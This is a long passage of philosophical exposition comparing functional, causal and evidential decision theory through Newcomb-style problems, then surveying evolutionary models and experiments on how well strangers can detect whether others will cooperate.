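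The theories also handle observations differently. A causal agent who has seen x treats it as a settled fact when evaluating each act. An FDT agent uses x to identify the output she is choosing, which is what her procedure returns for someone who has seen x. She allows that she might not have seen x if that output had been different.

### The twin, the boxes and the city

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent holds the twin's move fixed and finds that defecting pays $1,000 more either way. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

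An FDT agent holds fixed the payoffs and the fact that she and her twin reason alike, but lets her twin's move vary with her own. She cooperates because she gets $1,000,000 if their shared procedure returns "cooperate" and only $1,000 if it returns "defect".

In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent holds fixed the rules and the predictor's 99% accuracy, and lets the prediction vary with what her decision procedure returns, though she doesn't believe that her choice affects the past. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. She may be almost certain that the opaque box is full, because she knows that FDT recommends one-boxing. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that her procedure returns "take both", and on that supposition the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

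FDT differs from causal and evidential decision theory once Parfit's hitchhiker reaches the city. Causal and evidential agents hold fixed that he is safe, so they decide only whether to give up $1,000. An FDT agent holds fixed the breakdown, the fare and the driver's skill at prediction, but not his arrival. He asks what his decision procedure should return for someone in the city. The driver probably took him if it returns "pay" and probably left him in the desert if it returns "refuse". He prefers the first outcome, so he pays, even though he can see that he is no longer in the desert.

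### Acts and policies

The rule above chooses an act for one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. As far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

Suppose, for example, that two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each must press button 1 or button 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. To decide what her procedure should return for "red", the copy in the red room needs to know what it returns for "blue", and the copy in the blue room has the reverse problem. A policy such as "1 in the red room, 2 in the blue room" specifies both outputs. Because the copies run the same procedure, they can both arrive at this policy without communicating.

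FDT grew out of earlier work, including Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the source of the transparent boxes. In a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent judges policies by the probabilities she had before making any observations. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) argued that one rule could recommend both one-boxing and smoking. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report he later made public, Schwarz also sees a close resemblance between FDT and both Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory.

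### Precommitment and information

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for following functional decision theory. The first starts from a claim causal theorists accept, that an agent should commit to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it.

A causal theorist can reply that an early commitment affects the prediction, but a later act that merely resembles a committed one doesn't. A reader's comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a long essay against FDT, raises a different difficulty. In the example under discussion, nobody wants to hire a causal agent because he would steal once he was inside the house. The commenter asks why the agent can bind himself by deciding to follow FDT but not in any other way.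 If he could make himself honest before the interview, then under CDT he should do so.

A defender can answer that an FDT agent needs no earlier decision, because she applies the same rule whenever she chooses. This gives her an advantage when nobody warns her that a predictor is coming, but it doesn't give a causal agent who is already in the city a reason to pay.

The second argument relies on the view, common among economists, that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. In Wells's version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would pay not to see inside the boxes. An FDT agent wouldn't pay, because she leaves the thousand behind whether or not she can see inside. The argument counts against EDT but not against CDT, since a CDT agent wouldn't pay either.

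### Who gets the most?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on their third argument, that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They suggest that any parent, whatever their views, would be glad to hear that a daughter they love followed it. They think it would then be strange if some other theory were the correct account of rationality.

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) count Death in Damascus in its favour. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in whichever city she chooses, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A causal agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee, and may pay $1,000 to flee and die anyway.

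Blackmail is a more useful test because the same theory can look wise or foolish depending on when we judge it. In one of their cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless her victim sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average, while being someone who pays costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent pays. At the lower rate, the agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when refusing is certain to cost $1,000,000.

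In Schwarz's harsher version, the victim could avoid ruin by paying $1 and is certain that nothing like this will happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but this victim has already been blackmailed, and refusing can't change that.

As with the hitchhikers, which agents earn more depends on who is included. Among people already holding the letter, causal agents do better. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents may do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, since they would receive fewer such letters, but he doesn't think lifetime success shows which act is rational.

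*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the agent's theory as a variable that may affect the prediction. At one extreme, the theory alone determines the prediction, and only agents with a one-boxing theory find the million. At the other extreme, the theory has no effect, and two-boxers always end up $1,000 ahead. The argument from utility therefore depends partly on what predictors actually respond to.

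How well followers of functional decision theory (FDT) do also depends on how others treat them. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that nobody would want a daughter to follow FDT if her neighbours burned its followers at the stake. In reply to such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of superiority to "fair" problems, which they say include Newcomb's. They admit that they can't yet define fairness formally, and critics think the informal notion favours FDT from the start.

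Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse without anyone punishing them for it. A man knows having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children. Someone in his position who follows causal decision theory has none and is happier.

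One reader answered that if the correlation between generations is perfect, the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice. Schwarz replied that he had an imperfect correlation in mind. The case is awkward for the claim that FDT simply selects the best disposition to have, because the man's disposition doesn't affect whether he was born, and he would be responding to what FDT recommended to someone else.

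Schwarz would rather build a successful agent by changing what she cares about. Suppose the twins each serve five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves ten years. For an agent who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and it is better if her twin also stays silent. Likewise, CDT tells a blackmail victim to refuse if he is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, and such a person won't attract many blackmailers. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem hardly ever arises.

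MacAskill suggests that causal theorists evaluate both dispositions and acts by their effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This is close to Parfit's position on Gauthier, though MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because it covers two separate things, the rational disposition to cooperate and the irrational act of cooperating.

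### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes that box, she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to the agent's disposition again.

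CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the bomb. FDT's reasoning is that if her procedure returns "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb there, so she saves the $100 she would almost certainly have to pay if it returned "right". With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, "left" is the better output unless she counts her death as a loss of more than $10²⁶.

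MacAskill thinks this violates a principle any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility. The note and the open boxes have removed all uncertainty, so it no longer matters how reliable the predictor usually was.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents across all the possibilities this allows. If a trillion trillion people who would take the left box went through the experiment, about one would burn and each of the others would save $100. Taking the left box is therefore the best policy under the probabilities given in the problem.

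MacAskill objected to that standard with the example of someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Her original probabilities favour avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by the original probabilities is to choose whichever one she turns out to like. He is right about sandwiches, since following that policy is also the best act once she has tasted both. In Bomb, the best policy differs from the best act given what the agent knows, and Demski's reply doesn't explain why she should follow the policy.

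Another comment points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she naturally took it. FDT can then tell the real agent, who sees a bomb, to take the right box, because the simulation faced a different choice. The objection therefore works only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. But if she cares only about her own survival, this gives her no reason to take the bomb, because nothing she does will save her if she is the simulation, and taking the bomb will burn her if she is the real agent.

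*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) recommends keeping the advice but changing how it is described. On its account, the agent who takes the bomb is cooperating with her past self, which is a consideration separate from decision theory. That makes the advice easier to understand, but it concedes much of what MacAskill wanted. An agent may or may not care about loyalty to her past self, as with keeping her word. If she doesn't, she is in the position of Parfit's threat-ignorer, who dies over a coconut because he acts on a disposition that no longer helps him.

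### When does a prediction model a procedure?

FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's procedure, and many predictions may not. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another predictor has painted the clear box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour. Neither has modelled the agent's reasoning, so on the most natural reading, FDT treats their predictions as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

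Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks that doing so would make FDT much less appealing, since people who feel they should one-box don't usually care how the predictor works. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) again uses the example of a calculator to defend the theory. If you predict that the calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, you and the calculator both depend on addition, and a predictor and an agent likewise both depend on the agent's procedure. This is convincing if you did the sum, but you could also predict the calculator without adding anything, by guessing 76 because most answers in the exercise book are 76.

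Records of past choices are harder to classify. MacAskill lists them among the things a predictor could use without modelling the agent. But if she made an earlier choice by the same procedure and from the same information, the record of it is like the scribe's note in Paris, and FDT should count it. Since no two occasions are quite alike, the theory needs a standard for when they are similar enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of FDT requires an account of similarity between algorithms, and leaves that account to later work.

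Without such an account, FDT's recommendations seem to depend too much on tiny differences. MacAskill imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. Under FDT, these people should take both boxes. If instead somebody looks for the condition and puts in the money when she finds it, they should presumably take only one. Many cases lie in between, in which the person placing the money understands less and less of what she is doing, and somewhere along the series FDT's recommendation must suddenly change.

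MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a thing is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the calculator computes the negative of each of our answers. If the convention there is reversed, it computes the same answers as ours and writes them differently. The physical process is the same either way. Demski grants that such questions are difficult, but says they are also a problem for other theories once the agent is a program that can prove things about its own behaviour.

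### Supposing the impossible

What a procedure returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's procedure returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They add that nobody yet knows how to discover from observation and experiment which things subjunctively depend on which.

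Schwarz thinks the problem is more serious than a missing detail. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked this way, supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent could try to avoid this by keeping her beliefs about elementary arithmetic, but those beliefs entail that the supposition is false, so her probabilities would no longer obey the usual laws.

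It is also unclear how much else should change. Suppose FDT recommends one act in Newcomb's problem and another in a second problem. When the agent imagines a different output for Newcomb's problem, she needs to know whether the output for the second problem stays the same. If it may change too, Schwarz warns, FDT could recommend an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of choosing a different act in the second problem.

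Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is presumably impossible. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, because she doesn't yet know what her procedure will return. The reply shows that people can reason this way, but it doesn't give rules for settling disputed cases. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a causal agent in a deterministic world has to imagine acts that she can't perform. Schwarz denies that this requires anything mathematically impossible, because a causal agent who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her decision procedure told her to.

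He suggests an easier supposition for FDT: "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem." Such agents could exist, so the supposition is at worst false, not contradictory. Using it would bring FDT closer to the older idea of evaluating dispositions.

### A driver who reads faces

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay by looking at his face, not by simulating him. Whether he should pay according to FDT depends on how his face comes to show what he will do.

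The man's expression may reveal his own forecast, made in the desert, of what he would do in the city. He has then modelled his later decision himself, and the driver reads the result from his expression, much as the scribe copies the display. FDT can count this as subjunctive dependence even though the driver knows nothing about his reasoning, provided his forecast follows the same reasoning he will use in the city. If he instead forecasts by remembering that his family always pay their debts, he hasn't modelled his own procedure.

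The driver may instead have noticed that people with a certain accent or a certain way of standing tend to pay. His accent would have been the same whatever his decision procedure returned, so FDT should ignore the accuracy she gains from such cues. Suppose a lift is worth $1,500 to him and costs $1,000. If the driver is right 80% of the time, payers do better than non-payers. But suppose that among men with his accent she takes only 70% of payers and 30% of non-payers. Being a payer is then worth 0.7 × $500 = $350 to him, and being a non-payer 0.3 × $1,500 = $450, so an FDT agent refuses to pay. If his life were at stake, the difference between 70% and 30% would be enough to make him pay.

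Real impressions probably mix both kinds of evidence, and neither the driver nor the hitchhiker may know in what proportion. MacAskill's question about what counts as a model is therefore the most serious difficulty for applying FDT to ordinary judges of character. The problem of impossible suppositions matters less here, because Schwarz's substitute works well enough. We can ask how the driver would have reacted to a man who wasn't going to pay, and we don't have to imagine any change in mathematics to do so. But Guaranteed Payoffs applies however she formed her estimate. In the city, the hitchhiker is certain that paying will cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so under this principle he should keep the money unless he cares about his promise.

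A simulation is the easiest case for FDT, but it may also be one in which CDT gives the same advice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that realistic predictors would exploit statistical patterns among people, and that an agent should then take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating her thoughts, and if the simulation is conscious, Neal concludes that CDT itself recommends one box, because she might be the copy. With MacAskill's reading of FDT, the theories compare as follows:

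| What the predictor relies on | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, accent or another statistical sign | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| A model of her reasoning that isn't conscious | Both boxes | One box |
| A conscious simulation | One box | One box |

The theories disagree only in the middle row. A friend who thinks through what someone would do belongs there, and so does a driver who reads a man's honest forecast of his own choice. A stranger who trusts a pleasant face belongs in the top row, where an agent would gain nothing by switching from CDT to FDT.

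## Population models with partly visible character

A causal agent can't change what a stranger has already seen in her face. But some people are honest to begin with, and if strangers can tell, honest people may do better than others and become more common. Population models explore this possibility by letting each type of agent become more or less common depending on how well it does. Gauthier's condition treats the share of constrained maximizers as fixed, but in these models the share changes, and so does the value of being trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that "evolution" here need not be biological and can mean a change in beliefs and norms over time.

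### Frank's honest and dishonest types

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells an example from the economist Robert Frank. Two friends are thinking of opening a restaurant, where one would cook and the other keep the accounts. Each could easily cheat the other, so if they care only about money, they may never open it. They could go ahead if each saw that the other would feel too guilty to cheat. Frank (1987) built a model on this idea in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. Being known to blush when you lie is a great advantage when others have to trust you, even though the blush is embarrassing at the time.

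In the model, honest people have a conscience and dishonest people don't. For an honest person, the guilt from breaking a promise would outweigh the gain. Two people can start a joint venture, or each can work alone. Suppose two honest partners get 7 each and two dishonest partners get 4 each. In a mixed pair, the dishonest partner gets 10 and the honest partner gets 1. A person who works alone gets 4. Partners never meet again, so nobody has a record to protect.

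These payoffs, which leave out guilt, determine which type spreads. An honest person still keeps her word because she would feel guilty if she broke it, and causal decision theory (CDT) allows this. Her rivals follow CDT and care only about money.

### Visible, hidden and costly to check

If everyone can see everyone else's type, honest people deal only with one another and get a payoff of 7, while cheats get 4, so honest people take over. Frank points out in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that real societies contain both types, so character can't be that easy to see.

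Now suppose nobody can see anyone's type, and let h be the share of honest people. In a venture with a random partner, an honest person expects 7h + 1(1 − h) = 1 + 6h. A dishonest person expects 10h + 4(1 − h) = 4 + 6h, which is always 3 more, so honest people become rarer. Once honest people are fewer than half, they expect less from a venture than the 4 they would get alone, so they work alone. Dishonest people then have only each other as partners and also get 4, so both types do equally well, but nobody benefits from trust.

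Between these extremes, suppose an honest person can pay k to find out a partner's type for certain. If he is dishonest, she leaves and pairs up with someone else who has just left a cheat. Only honest people leave, so she gets 7 − k in either case. Without checking she expects 1 + 6h, so checking is worthwhile when

h < 1 − k/6

If k is 1, the threshold is an honest share of 5/6, or about 83%. Below it, all the honest people check, and they get 6 while the cheats get 4, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks, and cheats average more than 9 while honest people average not much more than 6, so cheating spreads.

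The population therefore settles at 83% honest, with 60% of the honest people checking. A cheat has a one-in-three chance of meeting an honest person who doesn't check, so he averages 10 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 6, exactly what an honest person gets. Cheaper checking supports more honesty:

| Cost of checking | Honest share | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 83% | 6 |
| 2 | 67% | 5 |

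If checking lowers an honest person's payoff by more than 3, honest people would rather work alone, and the result is the same as when nobody can see anyone's type. As long as checking lowers their payoff at all, honest people never eliminate the cheats, because they stop checking when cheats are rare.

### Overlapping signals

A mixture of honest and dishonest people can also arise when evidence of character is free but unreliable. In Frank's model, each person gives off a signal of trustworthiness, such as a tone of voice, whose strength is the average for their type plus a random amount. Honest people's signals are stronger on average, but the ranges for the two types overlap.

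An honest person uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely her partner is to be honest. With the payoffs above, she enters the venture if this probability is at least one half, which requires

f_H/f_D ≥ (1 − h)/h

Here f_H and f_D measure how common her partner's signal is among honest and dishonest people. If one person in ten is honest, she insists on a signal at least nine times as common among honest people as among dishonest people, but if nine in ten are honest, she accepts one up to nine times as common among dishonest people. Everyone wants the most trustworthy-looking partner available, so people end up with partners who look about as honest as they do.

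Frank assumed that some honest people give off signals that no cheat does. Even when honest people are very rare, those who give off these signals can recognise one another and get 7 while everyone else gets 4, so honesty spreads. When nearly everyone is honest, a cheat whose signals fall within the honest range can exploit anyone. If more than half of cheats can do this, cheats average more than 7 and cheating spreads. Somewhere in between, the two types do equally well. For the signal distributions Frank chose, this happens at only one share of honest people, and the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

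The first step depends heavily on the existence of signals that cheats never give off. If even the best signal were only twenty times as common among honest people as among cheats, an honest person would trust nobody until at least one person in 21 was honest. Until then, honesty would have no advantage.

### Mimicry and the secret handshake

The main threat to honest people is a cheat who looks honest. If cheats can look honest without giving up any payoff, they get 10 from every honest partner and eventually replace honest people. Nobody can then learn anything from how honest someone looks, and everyone gets 4.

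Frank answers that people can't fully control the relevant signals, such as blushing, the pitch of the voice and the movement of some facial muscles. This makes deliberate mimicry difficult, but cheats could still evolve to look honest. Frank's model excludes this by assuming that people inherit only the average signal of their type, so a cheat who happens to look honest has children who look no more honest than other cheats' children. The model explains how the two types can coexist when signals are imperfect, but not why the signals stay informative.

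In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered a signal that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, which he called a secret handshake. He considered populations stuck in an evolutionarily stable strategy that yields a lower payoff than another one would. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few mutants who do something else can't spread.

Suppose two people get 2 each if both use a new method, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they use different methods. When everyone uses the old method, someone who switches alone gets nothing. Robson's mutants give the signal, use the new method with others who give it, and use the old method with everyone else. If mutants are a share s of the population, each averages 2s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + s. Everyone else gets 1, so the mutants spread however rare they are.

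In this assurance game, mimics do badly because someone who gives the signal but keeps to the old method gets nothing from the mutants. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutants who cooperate only with each other can also spread, since they get 7 together and 4 with defectors. But mimics do well there, because one who gives the signal and then defects gets 10 from each mutant. The handshake can therefore solve an assurance game, which Gauthier later took as his starting point, but not the problem of trusting someone who would gain by cheating.

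### Observable and hidden preferences

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let people have any preferences over the outcomes of a two-person game. People act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If people can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives the highest average payoff two people can get by playing the same strategy. If they can't, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium in material payoffs.

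In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection can be stable when preferences are hidden, even if some people begin with a conscience. Mutual defection is not stable when preferences are visible, because newcomers who cooperate only with people who share their preferences get a payoff of 7 when they meet each other and lose nothing when they meet defectors.

Much the same holds for outcomes in which nobody randomises if people almost always or almost never observe each other's preferences. The exception is that even a tiny chance of observing preferences can upset an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise be stable, much as the secret handshake does. Mimicry is impossible in this model because people observe preferences directly.

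### Decision theories in competition

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates agents who differ in how they choose, whereas the people in Frank's model differ in what they want. The 10,000 agents play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. At the start, a third always defect (as causal agents would), a third always cooperate, and a third follow functional decision theory (FDT).

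Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of her partner's type that is right 90% of the time. After 100 pairings, the program copies 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also mutates 0.1% of the agents by giving each a random type.

An FDT agent assumes that another FDT agent with the same signal will make the same choice, so she cooperates when the signal identifies her partner as an FDT agent. She defects against everyone else, including partners she recognises as unconditional cooperators, whom Gauthier's constrained maximizer would treat fairly. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and the FDT agents go on to dominate the population.

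They do less well with weaker signals. At 60% accuracy or below, they always defected and did no better than the causal agents. At about 65%, they eventually took over. To see why, suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out. Let p be the accuracy of the signals and q the probability that a partner who appears to follow FDT really does. If FDT agents cooperate on that signal, each gets 7 when her partner follows FDT and has recognised her, and otherwise gets 1. If they all defect, each gets 4. Cooperating is better when

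1 + 6pq > 4, or pq > 1/2

Since q depends on how common FDT agents are, they need a minimum share of the population before they will cooperate:

| Accuracy of signals | Minimum share of FDT agents |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5% |
| 65% | 47% |
| 60% | 62.5% |

While both remaining types defect, they earn the same, so random mutation tends to keep their numbers roughly equal. This even split is enough for cooperation to begin at 65% accuracy but not at 60%.

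A random guess among three types is right only a third of the time, so the 65% accuracy the paper's agents need is nearly twice as good as chance, though the paper describes it as modestly above chance. Predicting better than chance also doesn't guarantee that cooperators do well. *Altruists with Green Beards* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) reports that selfish subjects earned more than conditional cooperators even though people could predict each other's choices better than chance.

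In another run, causal agents began with a large majority. FDT agents still took over within 1,500 generations, but without mutation the ratio stayed at about nine to one. The paper reports that FDT agents began to cooperate when the two groups were about equal, so they had reached that share through mutation, not higher earnings. This is puzzling if the signals were 90% accurate, since by the calculation above FDT agents should have begun cooperating at 6.5% of the population and spread without mutation.

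None of the simulated agents can imitate another type. In a population of FDT agents with 90% accurate signals, each agent averages 6.7. A defector who was mistaken for an FDT agent 90% of the time would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so defectors of this type would spread.

The paper also simulates Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is 99% accurate. FDT agents average 9,910 and causal agents 1,100. FDT spreads so fast that after 200 generations the results are nearly the same whether or not the population began with any FDT agents.

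FDT quickly took over in three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies, and in those three the predictor was at least 68.9% accurate. The condition for Parfit's Hitchhiker also applies here. At 68.9% accuracy, the larger prize must be more than about 1.8 times the smaller one for FDT to earn more on average. The program copies agents who earn more, so the outcome follows from these averages.

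### Success and rationality

We can use population models to work out which types will prosper if people recognise each other with a given accuracy and some of them can fake the signs. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* also aims to dissolve some of the dispute about what rationality is. It argues that the spread of agents who pay the driver would directly demonstrate the advantage of being willing to pay.

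Causal theorists already accept that agents who pay do better on average. A simulation that counts the people left in the desert as well as those rescued assumes an answer to the question of which agents to compare. In Wells's eye-colour case, one-boxing is a mistake, but it would still spread if it were inherited together with blue eyes.

In Frank's model, honest people can prosper while following causal decision theory (CDT). Selfish agents who follow functional decision theory might keep the same promises and spread just as fast, although some of their acts would be irrational according to CDT. At the model's stable mixture of honest people and cheats, both types earn the same, so their earnings are no reason to call either type more rational.

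## Experiments on predicting strangers' cooperation

The programmer chose the accuracy of the signals that the simulated agents received, and Frank assumed that honest people look more trustworthy than cheats on average. Experiments can test how well real people read one another, which affects how often a causal agent would lose out in ordinary life.

It also bears on Soares's claim, in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem. Besides the timid job candidate who misses out on $100,000 by looking shy, Soares mentions at least two unreliable acquaintances who can't hold down jobs. They think they are doing what is best for themselves each time they let someone down, and they blame bad luck for how others treat them. Soares thinks both would gain by becoming trustworthy, because they can't seem reliable while acting unreliably.

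The interview requires very little of the interviewers. Suppose a candidate who is going to be bold looks confident with probability p, and one who is going to be timid looks confident with probability q. A bold candidate who looks shy loses the equivalent of $10, so boldness is better when

100,000(p − q) > 10(1 − p)

A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between p and q is always enough. Most dealings offer a smaller gain relative to what one gives up, so it matters whether strangers predict each other's cooperation well or only slightly better than chance.

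### What counts as chance

In most of the experiments, strangers meet, play a single prisoner's dilemma and guess what the others chose. The share of correct guesses can be misleading because most players cooperate. If 66% cooperate and a judge guesses "cooperate" 58% of the time without looking at anyone, she will be right about 0.66 × 0.58 + 0.34 × 0.42 = 53% of the time, which is her chance level. She could reach 66% by always guessing "cooperate", but she would then never identify a defector.

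It is more useful to know how often judges expect cooperation from people who cooperate, and how often they expect it from people who don't. If the driver takes everyone she expects to pay, these rates are the p and q of the hitchhiker's condition.

### Games announced in advance

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known experiment in 1993. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for 30 minutes. The players knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. If both players in a game cooperated, each received $2, and if both defected, each received $1. If only one defected, the defector received $3 and the cooperator nothing. After the conversation, the players predicted each other's choices better than chance.

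In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the three earlier ones. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a judge expects cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that she expects it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means her guesses carry no information.

| Experiment | Players | Minutes together | Group size | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
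|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 30 | 3 | Better than chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 10 | 2 | Better than chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

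The combined odds ratio is 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Suppose that judges expect cooperation from 75% of cooperators, which is odds of 3 to 1. Dividing by 2.19 gives odds of about 1.37 to 1 for defectors, so the judges would expect cooperation from 58% of defectors and correctly identify only 42%. More suspicious judges, who trusted 60% of cooperators, would trust 41% of defectors. The more trusting judges are probably more realistic, since Sparks and colleagues found that players expected more cooperation than they got.

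The six results also vary more than sampling error would explain. The first of the three new experiments found no accuracy. The third found the most, but its players knew that their partners would learn their choices, so they had a reason to protect their reputations. Excluding that experiment lowers the combined ratio slightly, to 1.99.

The analysis leaves out players who told their partners they would defect. The partners always believed them, so including these players would have made the partners' predictions look more accurate. Leaving them out suits the hitchhiker's case, because a man who says he won't pay doesn't test the driver's skill at prediction.

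Knowing someone beforehand had no clear effect. In Brosig's data, the few players who already knew each other guessed correctly every time. In the first of the new experiments, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, compared with 74.5% expected by chance. Both groups were too small to show whether acquaintances are better judges than strangers.

### Small talk before a surprise game

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, kept the game secret until the conversation was over. They put 105 students into same-sex groups of three and let them chat for ten minutes. Each student then received $3 for each partner, to keep or transfer, and the experimenters doubled any money transferred. In each pair, a lone defector ended up with $9, mutual cooperators with $6 each, mutual defectors with $3 each and a lone cooperator with nothing.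 Students earned another $1 for each correct guess about a partner's choice.

The players cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. These totals imply that they expected cooperation from about 58% of the partners who cooperated and 57% of those who didn't.

Players may have based their predictions on their own choices rather than on what they had seen. In 87% of cases, players expected the other person to make the same choice they did. Manson and colleagues suggest that some defectors were avoiding the thought that they had cheated a cooperator, and that others assumed most people were like themselves.

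People who only watched the conversations on video had made no choice to justify. Seventy viewers who didn't know about the game until the video ended guessed correctly 228 times out of 409, against 210.4 expected by chance. By the same arithmetic, they recognised about 58% of cooperators and 52% of defectors. Their advantage over chance narrowly missed statistical significance and came entirely from viewers who watched members of the opposite sex, which nobody had predicted. Another 35 viewers who knew about the game from the start did no better than chance, although they could look for signs of dishonesty throughout.

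### Promises, warnings and the order of events

Judges have mostly done better when players were told about the game beforehand, even though telling them gives cheats a reason to put on an act. One likely reason is that players who know about the game can ask each other what they will do. Manson and colleagues point out that the task then becomes detecting liars. Fehr and Fischbacher also say that the favourable evidence comes from players who could make promises face to face.

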